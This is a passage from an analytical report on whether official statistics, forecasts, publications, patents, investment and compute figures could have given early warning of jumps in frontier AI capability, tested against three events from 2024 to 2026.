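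A better rival to the indicator is a straight line through past capability scores. The line cannot predict a jump, because a jump is a departure from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), names the assumption of continuity as the main limit of extrapolating trends. But a line can predict roughly when steady progress will reach a given level, so it is a serious rival for predicting results like the proofs of autumn 2026.

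A straight line through earlier test scores can also reveal a jump soon after it happens, when a model scores clearly above the line, as the full o1 did in December 2024. An official statistic that first moved in 2025 would have shown that jump later than the line did.

### The rival: expert forecasters

Forecasters can use the trend and everything else they know. About a year before the end of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people on where AI would stand by then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored their answers. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so as a group they were more inclined than most people to expect fast progress.

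| Benchmark | Skill tested | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

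The median forecast was almost exactly right for research and mathematics. The FrontierMath forecast was easier to make because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24 percent around the time of the survey. On cybersecurity, the forecasters expected a gain of 27 points, but the models gained 47.

Respondents also did badly on biology. OpenAI grades its models' risks in several fields, and the median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that the grade for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from "medium" to "high" in 2025, which it did. That alone does not refute a 30 percent forecast, but in their written reasons many respondents wrongly doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

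The forecasters were weakest on dangerous capabilities, where a government most needs warning. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations people gave for their Cybench forecasts and found two likely causes. Some had reasoned from how hard the tests looked without extending the existing trend, and some had expected companies not to report high scores. In the first case, extending the trend in a straight line might have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts.

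Other panels have also guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both groups underestimated progress on three well-known benchmarks.

The panel's miss in its spring 2026 survey was more instructive. The survey asked for the longest task that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, a stricter version of METR's time horizon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published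 a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model before the survey began, so most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year had already happened, but the experts had no published measurement of it.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, had a similar experience. On 14 January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the doubling rate since 2019, the longest time horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours.

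METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains that by early March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, had given up on the forecast. Nobody had yet measured a horizon of 24 hours, but Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours.

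The measurement alone did not justify so large a change. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Extending METR's trends from the revised estimate for Opus 4.5 gives about 7 hours for Opus 4.6 at the long-run doubling time, or about 8 hours at the faster doubling time since 2023. Both figures are inside the interval, so the result was compatible with no acceleration.

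Cotra also relied on evidence that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Outside the test suite, AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take people weeks or months. A forecaster can weigh such evidence in an afternoon, but it appears in a statistical series only if someone decided years earlier to count it.

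In August Cotra scored ten other forecasts from January, arranged in five pairs. In each pair, Cotra had given AI an 80 percent chance of doing the easier task by the end of 2026 and a 20 percent chance of doing the harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI systems had achieved a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and had beaten two Pokémon games, but were still far from organising a wedding. Cotra judged that mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, video and logistics were roughly on track, and milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected.

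Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but Cotra had asked for a paper good enough for a top journal, and readers objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write one. Still, anyone who read the scorecard the day it was published knew, several weeks before the first of the famous proofs, that AI was progressing faster in mathematics than an informed forecast had predicted. A statistics office would find it hard to give better warning than that.

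Forecasts also inherit the faults of the data behind them. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimates when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In three months, one of its forecasters moved their median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's revised task set among the reasons, along with results from new models, so part of the shift came from a change in how capability was measured.

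### What three events can show

Kaminsky's method was designed for much richer data than we have on frontier AI. The AI data form a single worldwide series with three events, two of them disputed. Berg and Pattillo used 70 crises in 23 countries to set their thresholds, and the method still missed most of the crises that followed. They warned that searching many candidate indicators against relatively few crises is liable to turn up "spurious success".

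Failure is fairly easy to show. An indicator that catches 80 percent of jumps would miss all three less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), so a statistic that missed all three almost certainly isn't that good. A single miss is weak evidence of failure, because even an indicator that good would miss at least one of the three about half the time.

Success is much harder to establish. An indicator that has nothing to do with AI and signals at random half the time has a one in eight chance of signalling before all three events. If all 28 indicators in the OECD.AI Index signalled at random like this, independently of each other, we would expect three or four to have perfect records.

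The choice of window makes matters worse. With the 24-month window used for currency crises, every day from September 2022 to September 2026 falls within the window before one of the three events, so no alarm in those four years could count as false. A 12-month window leaves only seven quiet months between September 2023 and September 2026, from the arrival of reasoning models to April 2025. An indicator that signalled an alarm every month would have been right in 29 of those 36 months. Twelve months is therefore about the longest window we can use here to tell a good indicator from a bad one. The seven quiet months deserve as much attention as the months before each jump, because if a statistic was just as high in the quiet months, there is little reason to think it gave warning.

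Waiting for more events may not settle the matter either. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments may respond to a warning and avert the crisis, so that a good alarm is counted as a false one. Companies could also change what they disclose once they know which figures officials are watching. With so few events to count, the case for an indicator depends largely on whether there is a good reason for it to move first. A developer has to obtain chips before it can train a larger model on them, but a firm can adopt a model only after somebody has built it.

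## Publications and patents

A new technique normally exists in a laboratory before it reaches a product, and for decades AI researchers wrote up their techniques early and in detail. Counts of papers and patents should therefore be more likely than most official figures to change before capability does. The process of turning documents into statistics determines how much of that lead time remains when a minister sees the number.

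### From document to statistic

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of that year's AI Index, relies on a program rather than human readers to decide which English-language papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, are about AI. The program first checks each title and abstract for exact matches with a list of 15,000 computer science topics. It then searches for related topics, using numerical representations of words in which similar meanings lie close together. Finally, it drops topics that fit badly with the rest and adds the broader fields to which the remaining topics belong.

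The OECD uses the same catalogue but a different rule for counting papers. According to its *OpenAlex Methodological note*, a paper counts if OpenAlex has tagged it with a topic from artificial intelligence or machine learning. Work on computer vision or speech recognition counts only if it also falls under one of those two headings, so the OECD expects its total to be somewhat low.

Early counts also tend to be too low, because catalogues keep adding old papers. *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) lists how many papers from each year were available from Scopus, a commercial catalogue, at successive dates. In the data from autumn 2013, the number of papers in all sciences had grown by 0.5 percent in 2012. By May 2018, later additions had raised that figure to 4.4 percent, so an early growth figure for AI papers could easily mislead.

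Patents are harder to sort. Patent offices assign each one to technology classes, but AI appears in products as different as medical scanners and lifts, so analysts usually search by keyword too. For example, *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) searched PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database, for 21 AI techniques and their synonyms from Wikipedia. PATSTAT also supplies Stanford's figures.

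The choice of method can reverse the trend. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) applied four methods, including one from the World Intellectual Property Organization and one from the US Patent and Trademark Office, to US patents granted between 1990 and 2019.

| Method | How it finds AI patents | Patents found | Growth in the last years |
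|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | AI terms in the text | 67,187 | Speeding up |
| WIPO | Technology classes, keywords and fields of use | 158,652 | Speeding up |
| Scientific citations | Links to AI research papers | 178,004 | Slowing down |
| USPTO | Machine learning | 595,047 | Slowing down |

All four methods agreed on only 1.36 percent of the patents. For the same country and years, two of the methods showed accelerating growth and the other two did not, so an official who treated acceleration as a warning would have seen one only with certain methods.

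### The life of one patent

Patent offices usually keep an application secret for 18 months. If a company had applied to patent a technique for reasoning models on 12 September 2023, exactly a year before OpenAI released o1-preview, the application would normally have become public in March 2025, six months after the release. If the examiners had taken two years to grant the patent, they would have granted it in September 2025, a year after the release.

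| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The company files its application |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first reasoning models |
| March 2025 | The patent office publishes the application |
| September 2025 | The patent office grants the patent |
| April 2027 | The grant enters the AI Index, if the Index keeps its present delay |

The application was filed twelve months before the event and published eighteen months later, so the warning came six months too late, even without counting the time governments would need to respond. The AI Index counts granted patents, so there the warning would come 31 months too late. One example patent in Stanford's chapter, for a headset display, shows a similar lag. Its number dates from 2023, when the application was published, but Stanford lists it under 2025, presumably the year it was granted.

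### What the counts showed before each jump

Stanford counted about 102,000 AI papers published in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024. Patent offices granted 3,866 AI patents in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, of which 74 percent came from China. In 2024 the number of papers grew by 6.3 percent and the number of patents by 8.2 percent.

Both rates were low by past standards. The same figures imply that papers grew by an average of about 9 percent a year from 2013 to 2023, and patents by about 30 percent a year from 2010 to 2023. If unusually fast growth is the warning sign, neither series showed it in the year that reasoning models arrived.

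Nobody could have read those figures in 2024 anyway. The edition of April 2026 had nothing later than 2024 for papers or patents. If earlier editions ran equally late, these were the newest data in print on the eve of each event:

| Event | Newest year in the AI Index | Time since the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | 2022 | 20 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 2023 | 27 months |
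| First of the mathematical proofs, September 2026 | 2024 | 20 months |

The gap before Mythos Preview is longest because Anthropic announced the model six days before the 2026 edition came out. At the time of each of the three events, the Index contained no data from the previous twelve months. Even with hindsight, only one of the three tests is possible, because the 2026 edition lacks the relevant 2025 data for Mythos Preview and the proofs.

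The OECD's charts had a different fault, a drop in the OpenAlex data in 2024. The OECD warns of the drop in its method note and attributes it mostly to one-time changes in data processing and interruptions in the data supply. An official who read the chart without this note would have thought that AI research was shrinking just as the models were improving faster.

Conference papers are a fairer test, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences and the programmes are public within the year. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers at five leading conferences from 2017 to 2025. NeurIPS, the last of the five each year, takes place in December, so anyone could have added up the year's total by then.

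| Year | Growth, all five conferences | Growth without ACL | Jump in the next twelve months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39% | 27% | Yes, reasoning models |
| 2024 | 19% | 29% | No |
| 2025 | 38% | 31% | Yes, Mythos Preview and the proofs |

With a threshold of 30 percent, the total for all five signals nine months before reasoning models and four months before Mythos Preview, and gives no signal in between. This pattern comes from one conference, ACL, which specialises in language processing. From 2019 to 2025 the number of ACL papers in the data rose in every odd year and fell in every even one. Without ACL, growth was almost the same in the quiet year as before the jumps. Berg and Pattillo warned of this kind of spurious success, which here required only one series and a convenient threshold.

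Paper topics followed events more than they led them. Until 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year at the five conferences had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and to 3,720 in 2025.

### When every paper counts the same

In a count, a routine application adds as much as a paper that changes how everyone trains models. Stanford's other example patents cover a way to allocate computing resources and a system that maps natural hazards. Both may be useful, but ten thousand more patents like them would reveal little about the next frontier model.

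Equal weighting matters more because the important work may not be among the papers counted. The organisations that write most of the papers no longer build the leading models. In 2024 universities produced 68.1 percent of AI papers whose authors' affiliations were known, and companies produced 11.5 percent. In 2025 companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models, and universities produced one.

Companies also account for fewer of the most-cited AI papers, with 19 of the top 100 from 2022 but only 6 from 2024. The real decline is probably smaller, because Stanford counts papers written jointly with universities separately. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers from 2024, so at least one of those was a joint paper. The ranking may also change as citations accumulate.

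However, evidence beyond citations also shows that companies are disclosing less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. Stanford University (2025) reported that Meta had published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 and that Google had published its report for Gemini 2.5 late. In the university's ranking of AI companies by transparency, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025, while OpenAI fell from second place to second-to-last.

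Secrecy affects the three events differently. Publication counts most clearly miss the ideas behind Mythos Preview, because Anthropic kept them secret. The mathematical proofs were published, but they were the event itself rather than a warning of it, and a count of AI papers might well exclude them as mathematics.

Weighting papers by citations would give more credit to important work, but citations take time. The OECD tries to allow for this by dividing a paper's citations by its age:

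quality score = citations ÷ (upcoming year − year of publication)

A score above 0.946 puts a paper in the top category. In 2025, a paper from 2024 with two citations would qualify, with a score of 2 ÷ (2026 − 2024) = 1. A paper with 5,000 citations would be in the same category, so the measure cannot identify a breakthrough.

Most AI patents receive their first citation two to three years after publication. In *Early identification of important patents through network centrality*, Mariani, Medo and Lafond (2018) found that patents gather citations much more slowly than papers do. Their measure, which corrects for a patent's age, identifies important patents sooner than a plain citation count does, but it still needs citations to accumulate first.

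### Counting the models instead

Companies that hide their methods still want customers to know about their products, so a count of models might work better than a count of papers. The AI Index uses a list from Epoch AI, whose staff select notable models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically important or attracting many citations.

Stanford's charts show 119 notable models in 2023, 98 in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and 95 in 2025. While the count fell, the highest ECI score rose more than twice as fast as before. Progress can speed up as the count falls if a few companies put more effort into each release.

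The second fall may not be real. Stanford's chapter lists 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, but Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35. The 14 extra models would turn a fall of three into a rise if the total for 2024 stayed the same. Epoch AI also keeps adding older models to its list, so the totals change between editions.

### What patent citations can reveal

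Patents are better evidence when researchers study how they cite one another. *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) compared the improvement rates of 30 technologies with the positions of their patents in the network of US patent citations. A patent is central if many chains of citations run through it. Technologies that build on central patents tend to improve faster. Centrality alone accounted for 64 percent of the variation in yearly improvement rates, and the relationship held up when the researchers repeatedly fitted it to part of the data and predicted the rest.

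That result is impressive because patent offices collect the data for legal reasons. A follow-up, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), used the relationship to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, covering nearly everything in the US patent system from 1976 to 2015. A government could use such estimates to decide which fields to watch closely over the next decade, including fields where nobody has measured performance directly.

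The method cannot detect a jump, though, because it assumes that each technology improves at a constant rate:

performance = starting level × e^(kt)

Here t is time and k is the rate, which the researchers estimate from the patents. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with slope k. A one-off gain such as Mythos Preview leaves k unchanged. Reasoning models did change the slope, but the method fits a single slope to each technology for the whole period. It also measures centrality three years after the grant. For the imaginary patent of September 2023, it would do so in September 2028, four years after the first reasoning models.

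### Searching papers for emerging fields

The United States has already tried to get early warning from scientific literature. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called FUSE from 2011 to 2017. According to IARPA's *FUSE* page, the agency started the programme because experts needed a great deal of time to find new technical capabilities, and few people checked the results against what later happened. The programme aimed to search papers and patents in English and Chinese and forecast emerging fields two to five years ahead.

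Klavans and colleagues, including FUSE's founding manager, recall that the main difficulty was defining success. Teams tried comparing their rankings with expert opinion, and later with how often researchers went on to use particular terms. Tiny fields produced huge growth rates, and information from the future leaked into the forecasting systems' training data.

After consulting likely users, the programme settled on a minimum standard. A list of terms would be useful if at least a third of them became prominent, and if the list included at least half of all the terms that did. For every success, such a list has two false alarms and one miss. Weather forecasters summarise this as a critical success index:

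successes ÷ (successes + false alarms + misses) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 1) = 25 percent

In their 2020 study, Klavans and colleagues applied this standard to a new method. They divided tens of millions of papers into roughly 100,000 research communities by who cited whom, and tried to predict which communities' share of world output would grow by more than 8 percent a year for three years. Communities scored higher if they were still at their peak, had mostly recent papers, had begun to cite newer work and published in leading journals. The method met the 25 percent standard in six of nine broad fields, and in ten of eleven disciplines within computing.

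Those successes exclude communities with fewer than 20 papers in the year of the forecast. With them included, the method missed the standard in every year. Excluding them made statistical sense, because a community could qualify by growing from five papers to seven. But new lines of research also start small, so the method worked best on fields that specialists would already have noticed.

The same study listed ten communities predicted to grow exceptionally after 2018 and included a promise to score the predictions later. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, looked for that scoring and did not find it. Gracia also found no public programme or commercial provider that had published an evaluation of its own past lists of emerging topics.

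Khanbayov and Kurban ran the closest thing to a fair test in AI. They settled on four warning signs using conference papers from 2017 to 2021, then checked which topics surged between 2023 and 2025. Of the flagged topics, 27 percent surged, compared with 13.5 percent of all topics. The signs flagged 63 percent of the topics that surged. That gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.42, which is better than chance but worse than the 0.25 of the best currency indicator.

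The signs flagged "reasoning and test-time compute" (methods that let a model calculate for longer before it answers) when applied to papers from 2025. The full data for that year became available about fifteen months after the release of o1-preview. The method also predicted a surge in papers rather than a gain in capability. Gracia makes the same point about a similar measure, which a fashion would satisfy if many people wrote about it.

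### Could anyone have read the signs?

Some of the ideas behind reasoning models were published well before September 2024. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that large language models solve more arithmetic problems when prompted to write out their steps. In May 2023, OpenAI researchers published a paper on training models with feedback on each step of a mathematical solution. A specialist who read both papers could have guessed that OpenAI was working toward reasoning models, but no count of publications would have distinguished these two from the other AI papers of those years.

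Finding early signs reliably across a whole field is much harder. *BackTrend* (2026) tested whether AI systems could find the early signs of 25 AI topics that had since become established, using only evidence up to the end of 2023. Every system scored low, even though some of the models had probably learned in training how the topics turned out, which should have made the task easier.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, built a forecasting test from 98,000 AI papers and had AI models generate a year's worth of future research. The generated papers were less varied and less novel than those people wrote, so such a system is poorly suited to anticipating a break with the trend. Newer models may well do better, and a government could run them on each day's papers at little cost, which would at least remove most of the publication delay.

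Publications can give early warning of a new technology when researchers write about it years before it goes on sale, as they did with the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir. Gracia ran a detector on old medical literature and found that it would have picked up the drug in July 2011, when only eight papers mentioned it and it still had a code name. US regulators approved the drug 29 months later, although other ways of dating the signal cut the lead to as little as seven months. Gracia chose the example because the drug is famous, so it is weak evidence of how often the detector is right.

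OpenAI did not have to publish anything comparable about o1. Earlier papers could show that training models to reason was promising, but the evidence that it had begun to work on a frontier model was in OpenAI's internal test results.

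## Investment, chips and computing power

A company can keep a new training method secret, but it still has to pay for the chips it trains on, usually months before the model exists. Spending and hardware should therefore be more likely than research papers to change before capability does. Evidence of them also reaches investors, chipmakers and customs offices, which the company does not control.

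### Venture capital

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for a share of ownership. The OECD takes its venture capital figures from the data firm Preqin, and a research institute in Slovenia processes them. According to its method note, *Preqin data*, the OECD identifies AI companies by Preqin's own categories and by keywords in each company's description, ranging from "machine learning" to "autonomous vehicles". It leaves out mergers and sales of existing shares because that money goes to another investor instead of the company.

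Every dollar of the remaining deals counts as AI investment, whatever the company spends it on. A firm that raises $1 billion for self-driving taxis adds as much to the total as one that raises $1 billion to train a frontier model. This affects the historical trend. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles attracted $147.4 billion in AI venture capital from 2012 to 2022, more than any other industry.

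That brief, published in February 2026, puts worldwide venture capital investment in AI at $8.3 billion in 2012, $257.3 billion in 2021, $123.6 billion in 2023 and $258.7 billion in 2025. Investment fell by 52 percent between 2021 and 2023, the last full year before reasoning models arrived, so anyone watching for a rise as a warning sign would have seen a fall.

Much of the fall had little to do with AI. Total venture capital passed $800 billion in 2021, when investors were backing remote work and telemedicine, and then shrank. AI's share was about a third in 2021, 30 percent in 2022, and 61 percent of a much smaller total by 2025.

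The series gave better warning of Mythos Preview. The 2025 figure was 109 percent above the 2023 figure, and the OECD published it about two months before Anthropic's announcement, which is fast for AI statistics. But investment had only returned to its 2021 level, so a threshold low enough to give a warning in 2025 would also have given one almost three years before the first reasoning model.

The early figures are also provisional. The OECD warns that Preqin often adds deals later, particularly small ones. A minister reading the 2023 total in early 2024 would have seen a different figure from today's, probably a lower one.

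Venture capital for generative AI, a narrower category, rose from $2.8 billion in 2022 to $15.3 billion in 2023 because investors were responding to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in late 2022. Reasoning models appeared the year after the rise, but the timing was a coincidence.

The generative AI category also leaves out much of the relevant money. Its total for 2025 was $35.3 billion, but the five largest AI deals that year came to nearly $63 billion, so at least $27 billion of that must have gone to companies outside the category. The OECD counts investments in Anthropic, Mistral and xAI under the industry heading "IT infrastructure and hosting", where the total grew from $47.4 billion in 2024 to $109.3 billion in 2025. A minister could have read about the five largest deals in the newspapers when they were signed.

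The largest gap is big companies' spending on themselves. Google DeepMind is one of the world's largest users of AI chips, but it belongs to Google and does not need venture capital. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies' AI capital spending would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. That is 2.7 times the world's AI venture capital for 2025, although some of the capital spending pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance.

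### AI in the official accounts

In September 2025 the OECD and the European Commission tried to estimate all AI investment, including what companies and governments spend internally. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* sets out the method. It starts with official totals for ten kinds of spending, such as research, computer hardware and staff training, and multiplies each by a share that stands for AI:

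AI investment = total spending on the item × estimated AI share

For computer hardware, the method estimates AI investment by multiplying total spending by the share of a country's information technology patents that concern AI. If that share is 5 percent and a company buys €1 billion of AI chips, the estimate rises by only €50 million. If the company also cuts its other hardware purchases by €1 billion, the estimate does not change. Delays in patent data also delay the estimates.

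AI investment in the European Union in 2023 was an estimated €257 billion, of which private organisations spent 73 percent. Under other assumptions the estimate ranges from €220 billion to €294 billion, according to the OECD. The central figure is almost thirteen times the EU's target of €20 billion a year by 2030. The EU probably did not exceed its target by that much, because the estimate includes a great deal that few people would call AI investment, such as shares of what companies spend on branding and design.

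The OECD published the 2023 figures 21 months after the year ended and a year after the release of o1-preview, too late to serve as a warning of reasoning models. They were still the newest estimates at the time. They are more useful for comparing how much different countries devote to AI, because the same method applies to each.

National accounts, the tables behind GDP figures, have no separate line for AI. Under the 2008 rules, a new data centre counts partly as a building and partly as computer hardware, and AI models count as software or research. According to the OECD's *Investment*, new rules agreed in 2025 add a category for "computer software, including artificial intelligence systems". Chips will still count as hardware, and the OECD does not expect data on the new category for enough countries until about 2030.

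The United States publishes its national accounts every quarter, so delay is a smaller problem there. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, trace how AI enters those accounts and find that data centres play a crucial part, with very large investment in 2025. An official could use such figures to follow a construction boom almost as it happened, but could not tell from them which company was about to train an unusual model or how much of the new capacity would be used for training.

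### What companies tell investors

Listed companies report their results four times a year and face penalties for misleading investors. The most useful reports come from Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips. Epoch AI lists its revenue from data centres by fiscal year, which ends in January:

| Year ending | Data-centre revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $15.0 billion | |
| January 2024 | $47.5 billion | 217% |
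| January 2025 | $115.3 billion | 143% |
| First three quarters of the next year | $131.4 billion | |

Nvidia announced its results for the year to January 2024 in February, seven months before o1-preview. If a tripling of revenue counts as an alarm, this was a correct one. Revenue did not triple the next year, and no jump followed within twelve months. For revenue to triple again before Mythos Preview, Nvidia would have needed more than $214 billion in the final quarter, well above its total for the previous three quarters, so the indicator gave no alarm before that jump.

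A threshold of doubling instead of tripling would have added a false alarm in February 2025. The one success may also be a coincidence. Companies rushed to buy chips after ChatGPT and GPT-4, whereas reasoning models depended on a new way of training. The extra chips must have made it easier to try new methods, but nobody could have told from the revenue which methods would work.

Documents for investors can also show planned spending. Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and an amended filing on 2 November disclosed $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments for compute (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

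Only $70 billion of this money, or 8 percent, falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is still a large increase on past spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

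A government could use the commitments to anticipate demand for electricity, or to see that a company expects to keep growing. It could not use them to work out how much compute would go into training new models and how much into serving customers. Some of the money does not pay for growth, because Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term contracts with cheaper capacity of its own. The first filing appeared more than six months after Mythos Preview, and its timing depended on a share sale.

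Filings may give better warning of a slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow, raise new money or draw on savings, so a change in financial markets could slow the growth of compute before any effect showed in benchmarks.

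### Why more compute usually raises capability

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each adjustment takes calculation. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion fragments of text takes about 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). With more compute, a developer can train a larger model, use more text, or both.

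In experiments, the prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. Researchers describe this with a scaling law:

error = minimum error + A ÷ C^α

Here C is the compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 percent of the avoidable error. Developers have repeatedly made these seemingly modest gains by using more compute. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

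Steady growth in compute can still produce a sudden change in what people can do with a model. Suppose a task has 100 steps, one mistake ruins it, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the model's error rate per step. The numbers are invented, but any long chain of steps behaves this way:

| Compute | Errors per step | Success on one step | Success on all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 0.02% |
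| 10 | 4% | 96% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 98% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% |

Tests of single steps show almost no progress after the first row, even though the model goes from useless to useful for someone who needs the whole task done. If writing a working exploit is like the 100-step task, a government that knew the compute exactly still couldn't tell at which row models become dangerous unless it had also tested them on writing exploits.

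A company's stock of chips may grow every week, but the company devotes a large part of it to a single training run only occasionally. If it waits longer than usual and then trains a much larger model, its capability record shows a jump even though its chip purchases rose smoothly.

### How the link breaks

Better methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, a rate chosen for illustration. An ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028. A rule that applies above 10^25 operations would cover a model with that ability built in 2025 or 2027, but not an equally capable one built in 2028.

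Prices give a rough idea of how uneven this progress is. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips explain part of the fall, so it doesn't directly measure improvements in methods. Even so, the range is so wide that a compute figure alone is unlikely to give a good estimate of capability.

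The other complication is that official training totals exclude the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each fragment of text it produces. For a model with one trillion parameters, an answer of 200 fragments takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, and the same answer after 20,000 fragments of working takes about a hundred times as many. Reasoning models get some of their advantage from this extra work. The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof also used compute to run models.

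Chip counts are also a poor guide to the capacity to run AI agents. In its *Data Insights* list, Epoch AI reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and newer chips have improved in both. Agent capacity was probably the better measure to watch for results like the mathematical proofs, but Epoch published the figure in November 2026, two months after the first proof.

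### Chip sales slowed while capability sped up

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power chipmakers add worldwide each quarter. These additions were growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Over the same period, the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index more than doubled. A minister relying on chip sales would therefore have expected AI progress to slow while it was speeding up.

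If chips take time to install and use, the surge of 2023 may have given warning of the acceleration in 2024. But then the slower growth since 2024 should have held capability back by 2026, and there is little sign of that. In early September the record score was only about two months behind Epoch's trend line.

Annual sales also cover only the chips added that year, while developers train on the whole stock. If sales were 1 unit in 2022, 6 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 37.5 in 2025, sales growth would drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, but the stock would still grow 2.7-fold in 2025, from 22 units to 59.5. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

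Computing power grew faster at the frontier companies than in the world as a whole. Other organisations have much of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out, but OpenAI's share has been growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold rise in two years. Researchers use the H100, the chip behind the surge of 2023, as a unit for comparing other chips.

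So the relevant input did not slow as much as the world total did. Nobody could still have predicted the steeper trend of September 2024 from OpenAI's figures, because its compute was growing about fourfold a year both then and afterwards. The figures also combine research with serving customers, each of which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. In 2024, most of the research compute went into experiments rather than final training runs.

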